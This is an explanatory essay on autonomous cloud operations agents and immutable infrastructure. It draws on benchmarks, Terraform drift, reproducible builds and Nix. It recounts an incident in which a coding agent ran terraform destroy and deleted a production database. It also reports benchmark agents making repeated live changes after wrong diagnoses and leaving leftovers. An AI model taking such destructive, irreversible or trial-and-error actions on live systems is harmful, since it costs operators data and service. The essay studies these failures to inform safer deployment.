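# Does immutable infrastructure make autonomous operations agents safer to deploy?

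## Operations agents and the ways of changing a running system

An operations agent is an AI system that inspects and changes running computer systems with little or no human approval of each step. It may deploy new software, repair an outage, or create and delete the servers, networks and databases that a company rents from a cloud provider. Immutable infrastructure, a practice about ten years older than such agents, means never altering a running component. To make a change, engineers build a new component that includes it, start the new component, and discard the old one.

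Engineers adopted immutable infrastructure to protect systems from their own hurried repairs. Now that software makes some of those repairs, the practice has a second appeal, because changes seem easier to check and undo when an agent can only replace components from written descriptions than when it types commands into live machines. It is hard to determine whether such an agent does less harm, partly because people use "immutable infrastructure" to mean several different things.

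### What an operations agent does

Human engineers mostly handle an outage in four stages: detection, triage (deciding which team should deal with it), diagnosis and mitigation (Shetty, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds*). Software can help with any of these without being an agent. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) separate copilots, which give advice for a human to judge and carry out, from operational agents, which pursue a goal by repeatedly observing the system and using tools. Of the 22 language-model systems they audited, fourteen were copilots, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could make changes, both within tight restrictions. Azure, AWS and Google Cloud now also offer agents for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Systems Foundation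 for Agentic Cloud Management*).

A short repair from *MicroRemed* (2025), a benchmark for repairs by language models, illustrates the work. The researchers overloaded the processor of one part of Train-Ticket, a ticket-booking application used as a test bed. Train-Ticket consists of many small programs, each in its own container, a package that holds a program with everything it needs to run and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes, the standard software for running many containers, assigns them to machines, replaces those that fail, and accepts commands through a command-line tool named `kubectl`.

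The agent, ThinkRemed, was given a report of the failure and began with three read-only queries. It learned that the service ran as a single copy, that the copy could use at most half a processor core, and that no autoscaler would add copies under load. It then looked for the same service in the `online-boutique` namespace, which belongs to a different application. This was apparently a mistake, but it was harmless because the command only read data. ThinkRemed then wrote a script to add more copies of the service. A second agent checked the result and found that the service was still overloaded, so ThinkRemed wrote another script, which raised the processor limit and restarted the service.

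Every change in that repair went straight to the live system. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious version. In its example, a service slows down after a routine deployment and triggers an alert. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries to distinguish between the likely causes, and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature. The remedy must then pass policy checks. It goes first to a small share of users and is rolled back automatically if things get worse.

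Agents typically seem to read a lot before they change anything. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 90 staged failures, they ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before the first change. Between 40.4% and 78.5% of the repairs worked, depending on the agent and the model (the models date from early 2026). When the agent had got the cause wrong, the repair still worked in 22% to 62% of runs, either because the agent matched the symptom to a familiar remedy or because it kept changing things until the failure went away. One agent, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. An agent may well therefore make several changes to a live system after misdiagnosing the problem.

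An agent may also leave things behind. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 pairings of agent software and model unrestricted ("root") control of the machines in 12 repair and deployment tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, for instance through a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up. Not every task had all three kinds of check, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a working system with leftovers from earlier work is very close to the problem that immutable infrastructure was a response to.

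### How a change is stated, and what happens to the component

People conflate two distinctions about changing a running system. The first is how someone specifies the change. An imperative change is a command to carry out, such as "open this port" or "start two more copies". Declarative configuration is a file that describes what should exist, and a tool works out the steps. The second distinction is whether the change alters a running component in place (mutable infrastructure) or replaces it with a new one (immutable infrastructure). The new one usually starts from an image, which is a fixed, versioned copy of the software.

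These are independent, so there are four combinations, and all four are in daily use.

| | The running component is altered | The running component is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | An engineer logs in to a server and edits a settings file | The command `kubectl set image` orders containers from a new image, and the old containers go |
| Declarative | Puppet or Chef applies a file of settings, again and again, to a server that stays up for years | A file in a repository names a new image version, and a program swaps the containers |

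People forget the lower left box, which holds configuration tools such as Puppet and Chef. These tools read a description of a server and correct the server until it matches. This approach is declarative, but the server still keeps the effects of earlier changes. *Immutable Server* (2013), an early definition of immutable servers, points out that nobody manages to describe a server completely, which leaves considerable room for unexpected changes in whatever the description omits.

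The case in the upper right box is less unusual than it looks. According to the Kubernetes documentation, when a command changes the template from which Kubernetes makes a service's containers, the running containers stay as they are and Kubernetes has to create replacements from the new template. ThinkRemed's second repair was a command of this kind, and it led to new containers.

Kubernetes slightly blurs the line between imperative and declarative changes because even its imperative commands work through a declarative system. It stores a desired state, and programs called controllers keep comparing that state with the actual one and correcting the difference, a process known as reconciliation. A direct command such as `kubectl scale` only edits the stored state. The command is imperative because no file outside the cluster (the group of machines Kubernetes runs) contains the new value.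 A command that uses a file can also be imperative. The Kubernetes documentation classifies `kubectl replace`, which overwrites a live object with the contents of a file, as imperative because the user still names the operation. With `kubectl apply`, the user supplies the files and the tool works out what to create or update, and `kubectl diff` shows the differences beforehand.

When left to choose, the agents in *SREGym* rarely made declarative changes. Stratus most often used `kubectl patch`, which alters chosen fields of a live object, for around 40% of its changes. Claude Code and Codex, two general coding agents, most often used `kubectl rollout`, which restarts a service by replacing its containers (29% to 40% of changes). The declarative command, `kubectl apply`, made up 4% to 5% of Claude Code's changes and was not among the top five for the others. This pattern probably reflects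 the setting as much as the agents, since the benchmark gives them a broken cluster and `kubectl` but no repository of configuration files.

### One wrong port, corrected in four ways

A port is a number that tells a machine which of its programs should receive a piece of network traffic. A Kubernetes "service" is a fixed address in front of a changing set of containers. In an example from KodeKloud's *Kubernetes Troubleshooting for Application Developers*, a service forwards its traffic to port 8000 while the program in the container listens on port 80, so nothing gets through. Benchmarks use this kind of fault too. Clark and colleagues inject a wrong port into the `user-service` of a mock social network, and *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fault as its worked example.

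**By shell command on the server.** Suppose first that there is no Kubernetes, and that an ordinary server running the web server nginx forwards requests to the application on another machine. The agent logs in and types:

```
sed -i 's/app:8000/app:80/' /etc/nginx/conf.d/app.conf
nginx -s reload
```

The first line changes the number in the settings file, and the second makes nginx reread the file. It takes a second or two. If the search pattern had been just `8000`, the command would also have changed a timeout of 8000 milliseconds further down the file. The correction exists only on this server. If four more servers do the same job, they need the same edit, and if this server is later rebuilt from an old recipe, the wrong number comes back.

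**By a direct Kubernetes command.** In KodeKloud's version of the fault the agent can change the live service object:

```
kubectl patch service user-service --type=json \
  -p='[{"op":"replace","path":"/spec/ports/0/targetPort","value":80}]'
```

Kubernetes records the new port number and redirects traffic across the whole cluster without restarting any containers. A tutorial from the monitoring company Elastic uses the same kind of command to cause the fault, by setting the port to 9999. The command has the same form whether it causes the fault or repairs it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, such commands do not go through change review, leave no audit trail, and provide no record of the configuration beyond what is live. The documentation recommends them for development projects.

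An agent can change a running system through **Terraform**, a tool that creates and manages cloud resources and Kubernetes objects from declarative files. For example, the agent changes `target_port = 8000` to `target_port = 80` in a file and runs `terraform plan`. Terraform compares the file with its record of existing resources, the state file, and prints the steps it would take. In this case, it would change one object and add or destroy none. The system stays the same until the agent runs `terraform apply`, which carries out the steps through the provider's API. `terraform destroy` deletes everything the configuration manages. Removing a resource's lines from the file and then running `apply` deletes that resource.

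Terraform belongs in both columns of the table. It changes this port number in place. But the provider doesn't allow some other settings, such as the image a cloud server starts from, to be changed on an existing resource, so Terraform deletes the resource and creates another. The plan shows whether Terraform will update a resource or replace it. Calling a system immutable because a team runs it with Terraform confuses the two distinctions.

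**By a new image deployed through a repository.** The agent can also fix the mismatch from the other end, by making the application listen on port 8000. That setting is in the container's image. Nobody is supposed to edit it in the running container, and an edit made there would be lost when the container is removed. Kubernetes' *Containers* says the correct procedure is to build a new image that includes the change and recreate the container from it. So the agent edits the application's source in a repository, where the version-control program Git keeps every earlier version. A pipeline, the automated path from repository to running system, builds the image, tests it and gives it a version number. The agent then proposes a one-line change to the file that names the version to run. Once a reviewer or an automatic rule accepts the change, a program in the cluster (commonly Argo CD or Flux)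 detects that the cluster differs from the repository and has Kubernetes start new containers and retire the old ones.

This arrangement, in which a repository is the only source of changes, goes by the name GitOps. The agent needs permission to write to the repository and no permission at all to change the cluster. The repair takes minutes where the direct command took seconds, and most of the minutes go on building and testing. (GitOps doesn't require a new image every time. Had the agent corrected the forwarding end, the changed file would have been enough.)

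### Where the practice came from

When servers were expensive, engineers maintained each one by hand for years. *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (Chad Fowler, 2013) describes the result. Someone edits a settings file during an outage and promises to put the change into Chef later. Scheduled jobs turn up that only one person knows about. Eventually nobody dares to change or replace the server, because nobody fully understands how it works. Engineers call such a machine a snowflake, since no two are alike. *Phoenix Server* (Martin Fowler, 2012) had already advised teams to wipe their servers at regular intervals and rebuild them from scratch. It described Puppet and Chef as useful against drift, but able to correct only the parts of a server they were configured to control.

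A team that often rebuilds its servers has little reason to change them in between, and several people drew that conclusion at about the same time in 2013. Thoughtworks (2013), a software consultancy, was recommending immutable servers by May. *Immutable Server* followed on 13 June and credited Netflix with already working that way, largely because new machines started faster from ready images. Chad Fowler's essay came ten days later, when his company had been trying the method for four months, and O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits it with the wider term "immutable infrastructure". Fowler argued from an analogy with functional programming, where a value never changes once set, and acknowledged that the belief in immutability's benefits there rested on "informal empirical evidence". He later told InfoQ that a server changed by someone for any reason should be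 marked for disposal. Container images then made replacement much faster, taking minutes at most instead of the hours needed for a physical server, and a practice once limited to enthusiasts became the ordinary way to run a container. O'Reilly's introduction warns that the term has no rigorous definition, which helps to explain why the two distinctions blur.

### The argument for agents

Advocates first made their case with human operators in mind. *What is immutable infrastructure?*, written by Badman and Robertson for IBM, describes a security update for 100 servers. Automation builds 100 new servers with the update already installed, tests them in isolation, moves the traffic over, and removes the old ones. If an update goes wrong, the team redeploys the previous image and doesn't have to work out what happened to a modified server. Databases and other persistent data are stored elsewhere.

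Put an agent in the engineer's place, and the case comes down to six premises:

1. The description that the agent works from matches what is running.
2. The agent can try a change on a copy that is faithful to the live system and separate from it.
3. A reviewer or a checking program can catch a harmful change before it takes effect.
4. Operators can restore the earlier version quickly and whole.
5. Whatever the agent can destroy lies within what operators can restore.
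6. A mistake reaches only a limited part of the system.

Agents cause fewer and smaller losses with immutable infrastructure than they would if they ran commands to change the same systems in place.

The claim that mistakes will be fewer needs different support from the claim that they will be smaller. Premises 1 to 3 concern how likely a mistake is. An agent that reads the right port number in an accurate file, tests its change on a copy and then has it reviewed has three chances to avoid breaking something. Premise 6 concerns how much of the system a mistake affects, one service or all of them. Premises 4 and 5 concern undoing a mistake. They are easy to confuse, but an operator may be able to restore the old image within a minute without recovering the customer records that the faulty version deleted.

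The premises also depend on two different parts of the practice. An accurate description of the system and review of changes before they are made come mainly from keeping declarative files in a repository, which a team can do while still modifying every server in place. Faithful copies and quick rollback depend more on building images and replacing servers, and a team can work this way even if its agent gives every instruction as a direct command.

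## Drift between the declared and the real system

An agent that works from files needs them to describe the running system accurately, and Premise 1 is that they do. Engineers call any difference between the files and the system "drift". They have argued for more than twenty years about whether to prevent drift or keep correcting it, and most infrastructure now combines the two approaches.

### Preventing drift and correcting it

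Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, divided server management into divergence, convergence and congruence. In divergence, live servers drift from their intended configuration, usually because people repair some of them by hand and miss others. In convergence, a tool moves the servers towards a target that covers only some of the files on each disk. In congruence, every server matches a complete description of its disk, excluding user data and logs. Congruence is defined by the disk's contents, not the server's behaviour, because a disk has a finite number of bits and nobody can test everything a server might do.

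They also suggested finding out which of these a company has by asking how a change reaches live servers, newly built ones, and any that were switched off that day. Different answers probably mean divergence. If someone readily replies that the tool manages a few hundred files, the company has convergence. If a program could rebuild the oldest and most complicated machine unattended in an hour, restoring only user data from backup, the company likely has congruence.

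An agent that reads the configuration of a convergent server learns only about the managed files, but unmanaged files can also matter. Two servers may behave identically today and still differ in an unmanaged file that next month's update needs.

The case for congruence is that the order of changes matters. A tool that changes a server normally runs on that same server and relies on its libraries, settings and kernel, so one change can alter how the next one works. Suppose two software packages each overwrite the same shared library. The server keeps the version from whichever package was installed last. Neither package has to list the other as a requirement, so the installer gives no warning.

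If some servers received changes in the order A, B, C and others in the order A, C, B, the company may now have two kinds of server, and its engineers have to test every later change on both. Testing every order is impractical because M changes can be ordered in M! ways. With eight changes and an hour per test, the work would take 8! = 40,320 hours, or 4.6 years. Traugott and Brown concluded that the method that takes the least work is to keep the one order already tested and add corrections only at the end.

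Declarative files don't escape this argument. In their view no language, declarative or imperative, could fully describe a disk while ignoring order and history, with the exception of a description that simply lists the disk's entire contents. An image is a description of that kind. People were already copying disk images in 2002, but they went on to make small changes to each copy for years. Immutable infrastructure forbids the small changes. Inside a component started from an image, then, premise 1 holds more or less by construction, as long as nobody edits the running copy. (Whether a second build of the image would have the same contents is a separate matter.)

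The argument is less rigorous than its factorials make it look. Traugott and Brown called it a thought experiment and said they had not proved the link between theory and practice. They also developed ISconf, the only specifically congruent tool they knew of. Burgess and Couch showed in *On system rollback and totalised fields* (2021) that applying the same changes in the same order produces matching machines only if the machines started out identical and nothing else changed them. A quick repair to a single server would violate the second condition.

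Mark Burgess, who created the configuration tool cfengine in the 1990s, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. When a machine fails, generally nobody knows what state it is in, so a recipe that assumes a known starting point is useless just when people need it. *Testable System Administration* (2011) compares the alternative, specifying the desired state, to satellite navigation, where the driver enters a destination and the device works out a new route whenever a road is closed.

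In symbols, a correction C is convergent if C(s) = s* for any starting state s, where s* is the desired state. This means C(s*) = s*, so running the correction again changes nothing. In Burgess's example, a web server's settings file has a line listing its modules. The administrator declares that the list must contain PHP and must not contain a certain insecure module. Cfengine edits those two items, and the administrator needn't know what else is in the file or who put it there.

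Correcting drift early and often also makes the right repair easier to find. Burgess's *Theoretical System Administration* models a system's state as a point on a grid and each primitive change as a step. The number of steps needed to return to the intended state grows only in proportion to the distance, but the number of possible routes grows exponentially. Someone who doesn't know the remedy has to search among those routes, and an agent called to a server after a year of unrecorded repairs is in roughly that position.

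Convergence also has drawbacks. Burgess and Couch compare a convergent correction to multiplication by zero, which always gives the same result, so the administrator knows the system's final state but can't work out from it what the earlier state was. The order of corrections also stops mattering only when every setting can change independently of the others. *Testable System Administration* acknowledges that no real operating system works this way, largely because packages tie settings together, as in the `foo` and `bar` example. Traugott and Brown conceded that convergent tools are better at repairing a system because they detect deviations themselves, whereas a congruent system relies on separate monitoring and then a rebuild.

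A Kubernetes cluster combines the two approaches. The image fixes a container's software in advance, which is close to congruence. Controllers keep correcting the number of copies of each container, the port numbers and the choice of image, which is convergence. Much of the drift that an operations agent meets is therefore outside the images, in things like ports, permissions, networks and databases.

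### The three records Terraform compares

Terraform, which manages many of those things, works with three versions of the system, described in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025). The configuration files contain what people want. The state file records the resources Terraform manages and their last known settings. The third version is the real resources, which only the cloud provider can report on, one at a time.

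Terraform's state file maps the names in a configuration to real resources. A configuration may describe a server called `web`, while the provider identifies the machine as `i-1234`. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state file and identified resources by tags, but some resources and some providers don't support tags. Before any operation, Terraform refreshes the state file by querying the provider for the current settings of the resources in it (HashiCorp's *State*). It then works out a plan.

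Each pair of records can disagree, with different results.

| Records that disagree | Example | Result of the next `terraform apply` |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and state file | The files describe a running server that the state file does not list | Terraform tries to create a second server beside the first |
| State file and real resources | Someone creates a network in the provider's web console, so the state file has no entry for it | Terraform leaves the network alone, and the plan omits it |
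| Configuration and real resources | Someone changes a live port to 80 while the file still has 8000 | Terraform changes the port back to 8000 |

The opposite mismatch in the top row is more dangerous. If the state file lists a database that the configuration doesn't describe, Terraform treats the database as removed and deletes it.

The middle row is the most likely to mislead an agent. A plan that reports no changes is evidence only about resources in the state file. An agent that takes it as proof that the description is accurate could miss an entire network, or a firewall rule that someone created by hand during an outage.

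### When reconciliation reverses a repair

Much drift begins with a sensible decision. Yang and colleagues interviewed people at a major cloud provider, who described engineers bypassing their configuration files to fix an outage quickly, test performance settings, or turn on extra logging while looking for a fault. Companies might give any of these jobs to an operations agent. Stratus's most common change in *SREGym* was a patch to a live object, which would create drift in any company that practises GitOps.

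In the wrong-port example, an agent might patch the live service to use port 80, confirm that requests get through, and close the incident. The file in the repository still contains 8000. The agent has ended the outage but created drift, because the live service now uses the correct port while the declared value is still wrong.

How long the repair lasts depends on the reconciling program. CFEngine, the current version of Burgess's tool, runs every five minutes by default, so it may undo a manual correction to something it manages before the agent has finished its final report. A program that automatically keeps a cluster in line with a repository could be about as quick. With Terraform, the port stays at 80 until someone next runs `terraform apply`, perhaps weeks later and for an unrelated purpose. The plan would show the port changing from 80 to 8000, but not why it was 80. If a pipeline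 approves plans automatically, the outage comes back, and the most recent change anyone remembers making is unrelated to ports.

According to a GNU (2001) page about cfengine, the tool always brings a system closer to its defined configuration and "never makes it worse". This is true only while the defined configuration is better than the live one, which it often isn't after an emergency repair.

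The agent might also respond to the returning fault by patching the port again, and the reconciling program would then restore 8000 again. Traugott and Brown listed two automatic programs changing the same machine as a cause of divergence, and separately warned of a tool that repeatedly replaces the same file. An agent that can write only to the repository can't enter this loop. An agent with access to both the cluster and the repository has to follow a live fix by proposing the matching change to the file before it closes the incident.

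### The DataTalks.Club incident

On the evening of 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, which runs data engineering courses. Alexey Grigorev, who operated the system, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to help move a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He already had a Terraform configuration for the DataTalks.Club course platform and decided to add the new site to it. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

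At about 10 p.m. Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. A long list of new resources appeared, even though the infrastructure already existed, so he stopped the agent and asked why. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and had planned to build everything from scratch. He cancelled the operation, but it had already created some duplicates.

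Grigorev told the agent to use the AWS command-line tool to work out which resources were new, and to delete only those. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them. Meanwhile, he fetched the archived Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the old resources with the new.

The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice. Later the agent wrote that it could not finish the deletions the way it had been doing them and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" since Terraform had created the resources. This seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead. But the state file now listed the course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, private network, container cluster and load balancers, along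 with the machine used to reach the network from outside.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. AWS took a snapshot of it every night, and the console still listed the event from 2 a.m., but Grigorev couldn't open the snapshot. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots. They also found one snapshot on their side that he couldn't see, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

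Terraform was declarative throughout, and it carried out each command correctly. Because the state file was missing, it created everything in the declared configuration. Once the old state file was in place, `destroy` deleted the course platform. A refresh would not have revealed a problem, because the old file accurately recorded real resources. The agent wrongly treated that file as a record of what Terraform had created that night.

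In this incident the imperative method was arguably safer. Deleting resources through AWS commands forced the agent to name each one, and Grigorev reports no loss from that stage, whereas `terraform destroy` took its targets from a file. But the declarative files made much of the recovery easy. While he waited for AWS, Grigorev used Terraform to rebuild the other parts of the platform fairly quickly. The files also described the database server, but they couldn't restore its contents.

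It is hard to say how much the agent was to blame. Grigorev took responsibility for delegating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` to it and for trusting backups he had not fully tested. Following the agent's first advice would have kept the course platform out of the configuration he was changing that night, but he later accepted its last suggestion, which was wrong, because it sounded tidy. A tired engineer could have made the same mistake, although one who had personally swapped the state files might have remembered doing so.

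Grigorev afterwards moved the state file to Amazon's storage service, where he can access it from any computer he uses. That would have prevented the duplicates, but it wouldn't have made `terraform destroy` safe, since the shared file also lists the production database. To protect the database, he turned on deletion protection in both the Terraform configuration and AWS, though he notes that someone can still switch it off from the command line. He also set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage and a nightly job that restores a copy of the database and runs a query on it. The agent may no longer write files or execute commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands himself, which gives up most of the convenience of having an agent.

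### Using agents to find and repair drift

Agents that can cause drift might also find it, but they see the real system only through tools, which can be wrong. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether machine 1 is reachable by contacting its recorded network address. If the network has since given that address to another device, that device answers, and the agent concludes that machine 1 is healthy. *Testable System Administration* made the general point in 2011 that people have to trust the measurement when they check a system against a model.

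RIVA splits the work between two agents. The verifier reads the specification and picks a property to check, such as whether a machine is reachable. The tool generation agent devises a check, runs it, and adds the result and a short interpretation to a shared history. It must use a different tool the next time it checks the same property. The verifier may conclude only when the history contains K different checks, on the theory that two tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

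The researchers compared RIVA with an ordinary single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. Both used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. To simulate a faulty tool, the researchers made either the tool that fetches logs or the tool that fetches performance measurements return nothing, with no error message.

| Share of tasks solved | All tools working | Log tool faulty | Measurement tool faulty |
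|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring a second check made a large difference. Requiring a third reduced the score to zero, because the test environment didn't offer three distinct ways to check the same thing, and the agents kept looking for a third until they ran out of steps. The better scores with a faulty tool are odd. Abuzakuk and colleagues noticed a similar effect in the single agent on the easiest tasks, and think an empty log spared it a lot of distracting text. With five runs per task, some of the effect may be noise. But in tasks that required locating a fault, RIVA's score fell from 40% to 20% when a tool was faulty.

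These results are only indirect evidence about drift. The tasks came from AIOpsLab, where agents detect, locate and explain faults in a running application, and none required comparing Terraform files with the resources in a real cloud account. The paper calls for a benchmark closer to real deployments. A newer model would probably score higher, but the best score in the table still leaves almost half the tasks unsolved. An agent that is wrong that often about what is running isn't a good judge of whether the files are accurate.

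Yang and colleagues' system, NSync, starts from a more reliable source, the cloud provider's log of API requests (CloudTrail on AWS). Changes made through Terraform, a web console or a command all reach the provider as API requests, so the log records them. NSync reads the log and edits the Terraform files to match what happened, so that an emergency fix becomes part of the declared configuration and the next `apply` leaves it in place.

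NSync first discards requests that only read data. A language model labels each remaining request as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. Fixed rules then reduce the list to its lasting effects. If someone created a server and changed it three times, NSync keeps only the creation, because it can look up the final settings later. An attachment followed by a detachment cancels out. An agent then edits the Terraform files. It can't test its edits on the live system, so it relies on a read-only report of which resources still differ from the files and on reviewing its own edits. It also keeps notes on each project for next time.

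The researchers tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, which had between 47 and 1,930 resources each. The average case involved eight to ten real changes among hundreds or thousands of log entries. They compared NSync with a general agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ordinary tools for editing files and running commands. NSync produced a correct edit on the first attempt in 80% of cases, and the general agent did so in 49%. Given three attempts, NSync produced at least one correct edit in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for the general agent.

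The 80% figure is more useful to an operator. The researchers could pick out the correct attempt because they had created the drift and knew the answer. An operator can run `terraform plan` on each attempt, but the plan omits any new resource that is missing from the edited files. The drift was also convenient because the researchers produced it by applying altered Terraform configurations, so a Terraform file described every case.

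Terraform's plan treats the configuration files as correct and proposes to reverse any change not recorded in them. Faced with pages of this output, the general agent sometimes concluded that it should apply the existing configuration, which would have undone the changes it was supposed to preserve. Much of NSync's advantage came from replacing the plan with its own report. Without that report, NSync's three-attempt score on one project fell from 98% to 60%.

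NSync also treats every change it finds as wanted. If an agent misdiagnoses an outage and opens a port to the whole internet, NSync will add the open port to the configuration, and reconciliation will then keep it open. Yang and colleagues leave telling wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work. A stronger model would help with editing the configuration, but the log records what someone did and often not why. An agent could record the reason when it makes the change, for instance by attaching the incident number and stating whether the fix is temporary, which may be easier than inferring the reason afterwards.

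The CloudTrail log could also have helped Grigorev, although NSync doesn't solve the problem he had. CloudTrail records each creation as it happens, so even without a state file, the agent could have listed the resources created after 10 p.m. That list would have separated the duplicates from a database that had been in use for years.

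## Reproducible environments and trying a change on a copy

An agent with an accurate description of a system can still be wrong about what a change will do to it. It can find out by trying the change on a copy of the system first. The agents in *SREGym* made their failed repairs on the cluster they were supposed to fix. On a copy, those attempts would have wasted only time. Premise 2 is that operators can give an agent a faithful copy that is separate from the live system.

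Anyone can start the same image twice, which helps when testing a change on a copy. But testing a change usually also means building something new, and a second build from the same instructions often differs from the first.

### Same recipe, same versions, same bits

Engineers usually build a container image from a Dockerfile, a short list of instructions that names an existing image to start from, packages to add and files to copy in. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes three senses in which such an image can be reproducible. In the weakest sense, the same Dockerfile still produces an image, which may differ from the original. In a stronger sense, the new image contains the same packages at the same versions. In the strictest sense, the two images are identical bit for bit, which anyone can check by comparing their hashes (short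 fingerprints computed from the contents).

Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, gives an example of a recipe that guarantees very little:

```
FROM python:3.11-slim
RUN pip install flask requests
COPY app.py /app/
```

The publisher of `python:3.11-slim` can attach that name to a newer image at any time, and `pip` installs whichever versions of the two packages are current that day. The corrected recipe begins with `python:3.11@sha256:5be4...` and specifies `flask==3.0.0`. The characters after the `@` are an image digest, a hash of the image, so they can refer to only one image. The recipe also sets a fixed date for timestamps, and two builds of it matched exactly.

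This recipe still leaves the versions of Flask's dependencies up to `pip`. A lock file specifies the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, and usually includes a hash of each download.

To measure how much image builds change over time, Malka and his co-authors took 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 3,836 (72%) still produced an image. The researchers could compare the packages with those in the original image for 1,096 of these. Of those 1,096, 70 had the same version of every package, and 573 had the same packages, ignoring versions. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Recommended practices such as pinning versions helped only a little, perhaps because few Dockerfiles also pin indirect dependencies.

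Solarin built each of 1,123 Dockerfiles twice with the same tools, which removed most of the effect of time from the comparison. Even so, only 30 (2.7%) produced bit-for-bit identical images. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 identical. Many of the remaining differences were in logs and caches, which rarely affect how a program behaves. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language from its published recipe, two of its five layers differed from the published ones, by nine bytes and two bytes in size.

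An agent trying out a change needs a copy with the same software versions, more or less, but the copy doesn't have to be identical bit for bit. A different library version might change the result of a test, but a different timestamp in a log won't. Identical bits do have the advantage that a program can confirm them quickly.

Operators can avoid most of these problems by starting the copy and the live system from one stored image instead of rebuilding it. Both then have the same bits, however badly the Dockerfile is written. This works only if the pipeline deploys the image it tested, rather than building another from the same recipe, and if someone keeps that image. Malka and colleagues found the original locations of 3,620 images in GitHub's logs, but 2,079 of the images were no longer available.

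The agent has to rebuild the image when it changes what is inside, as it did in the last version of the wrong-port repair. If the Dockerfile doesn't pin package versions, the rebuild also brings in every package update released since the previous build. If the new container fails, the agent has to work out whether the port change or one of the updates caused the failure.

### How Nix fixes the inputs

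Nix is a package manager, a program that builds and installs other software. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) describes Nix's central idea, which comes from functional programming. Nix treats a package as the output of a function whose inputs are the source code, the build script and all the other packages the build needs. If any input changes, the result is a different package.

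Nix puts this into practice through names. It keeps each package in its own directory in the Nix store, normally `/nix/store`, and the directory's name contains a hash of the inputs. Leaving out some details, for a package *p* that depends on packages *d*₁ to *d*ₙ:

name(*p*) = hash(source, build script, settings, name(*d*₁), …, name(*d*ₙ))

Because each dependency's name contains its own hash, a change to one low-level library changes the name of everything built on it. Two versions of the encryption library OpenSSL would have separate directories, such as these (with invented, shortened hashes):

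```
/nix/store/a1f9...-openssl-3.0.14
/nix/store/7kq2...-openssl-3.3.1
```

A program built with the older version refers to it by its full path, so installing the newer one doesn't affect that program. Unlike the packages in *Why Order Matters*, two packages in the Nix store can't overwrite the same shared library, so the order of installation doesn't matter. Nix thus comes close to the order-free description that Traugott and Brown thought impossible, but only for the contents of the store, since the state of a database elsewhere on the disk still depends on past changes to it.

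Nix also builds each package in a sandbox, which hides any software on the machine that the recipe doesn't mention. Someone who forgets to list a library gets a failed build, rather than a package that works only on machines where the library is already installed. The recipe contains the expected hash of any source code downloaded from the internet, and Nix rejects a download that doesn't match. A lock file can record the exact revision of the package collection, so an agent's test machine and a production server that use the same file get the same recipes.

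*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) explains that Nix works out a directory's name from its build recipe before it builds anything. Two machines can therefore have directories with the same name but slightly different contents. Malka and Engelen's system, Lila, collects signed hashes of the actual contents from independent builders, so that people can see where builds disagree.

### How often Nix builds match bit for bit

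In their 2025 study, Malka and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection, about four months apart, from July 2017 to April 2023. In 2024, one to seven years after the snapshots, they rebuilt the packages on their own machines, for a total of 709,816 builds, and compared the results with the files that the project's build servers had originally produced.

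In every snapshot, more than 99.6% of the packages still built. The share that were bit-for-bit identical rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023, while the number of packages listed for building grew from 13,527 to 53,432. The exception was June 2020, when an update to `pip` changed how it compiled Python packages. Only 6% of Python packages matched in that snapshot, but 98% did by April 2023. Perl packages stayed above 98% throughout, while Haskell packages stayed around 60% and declined slightly.

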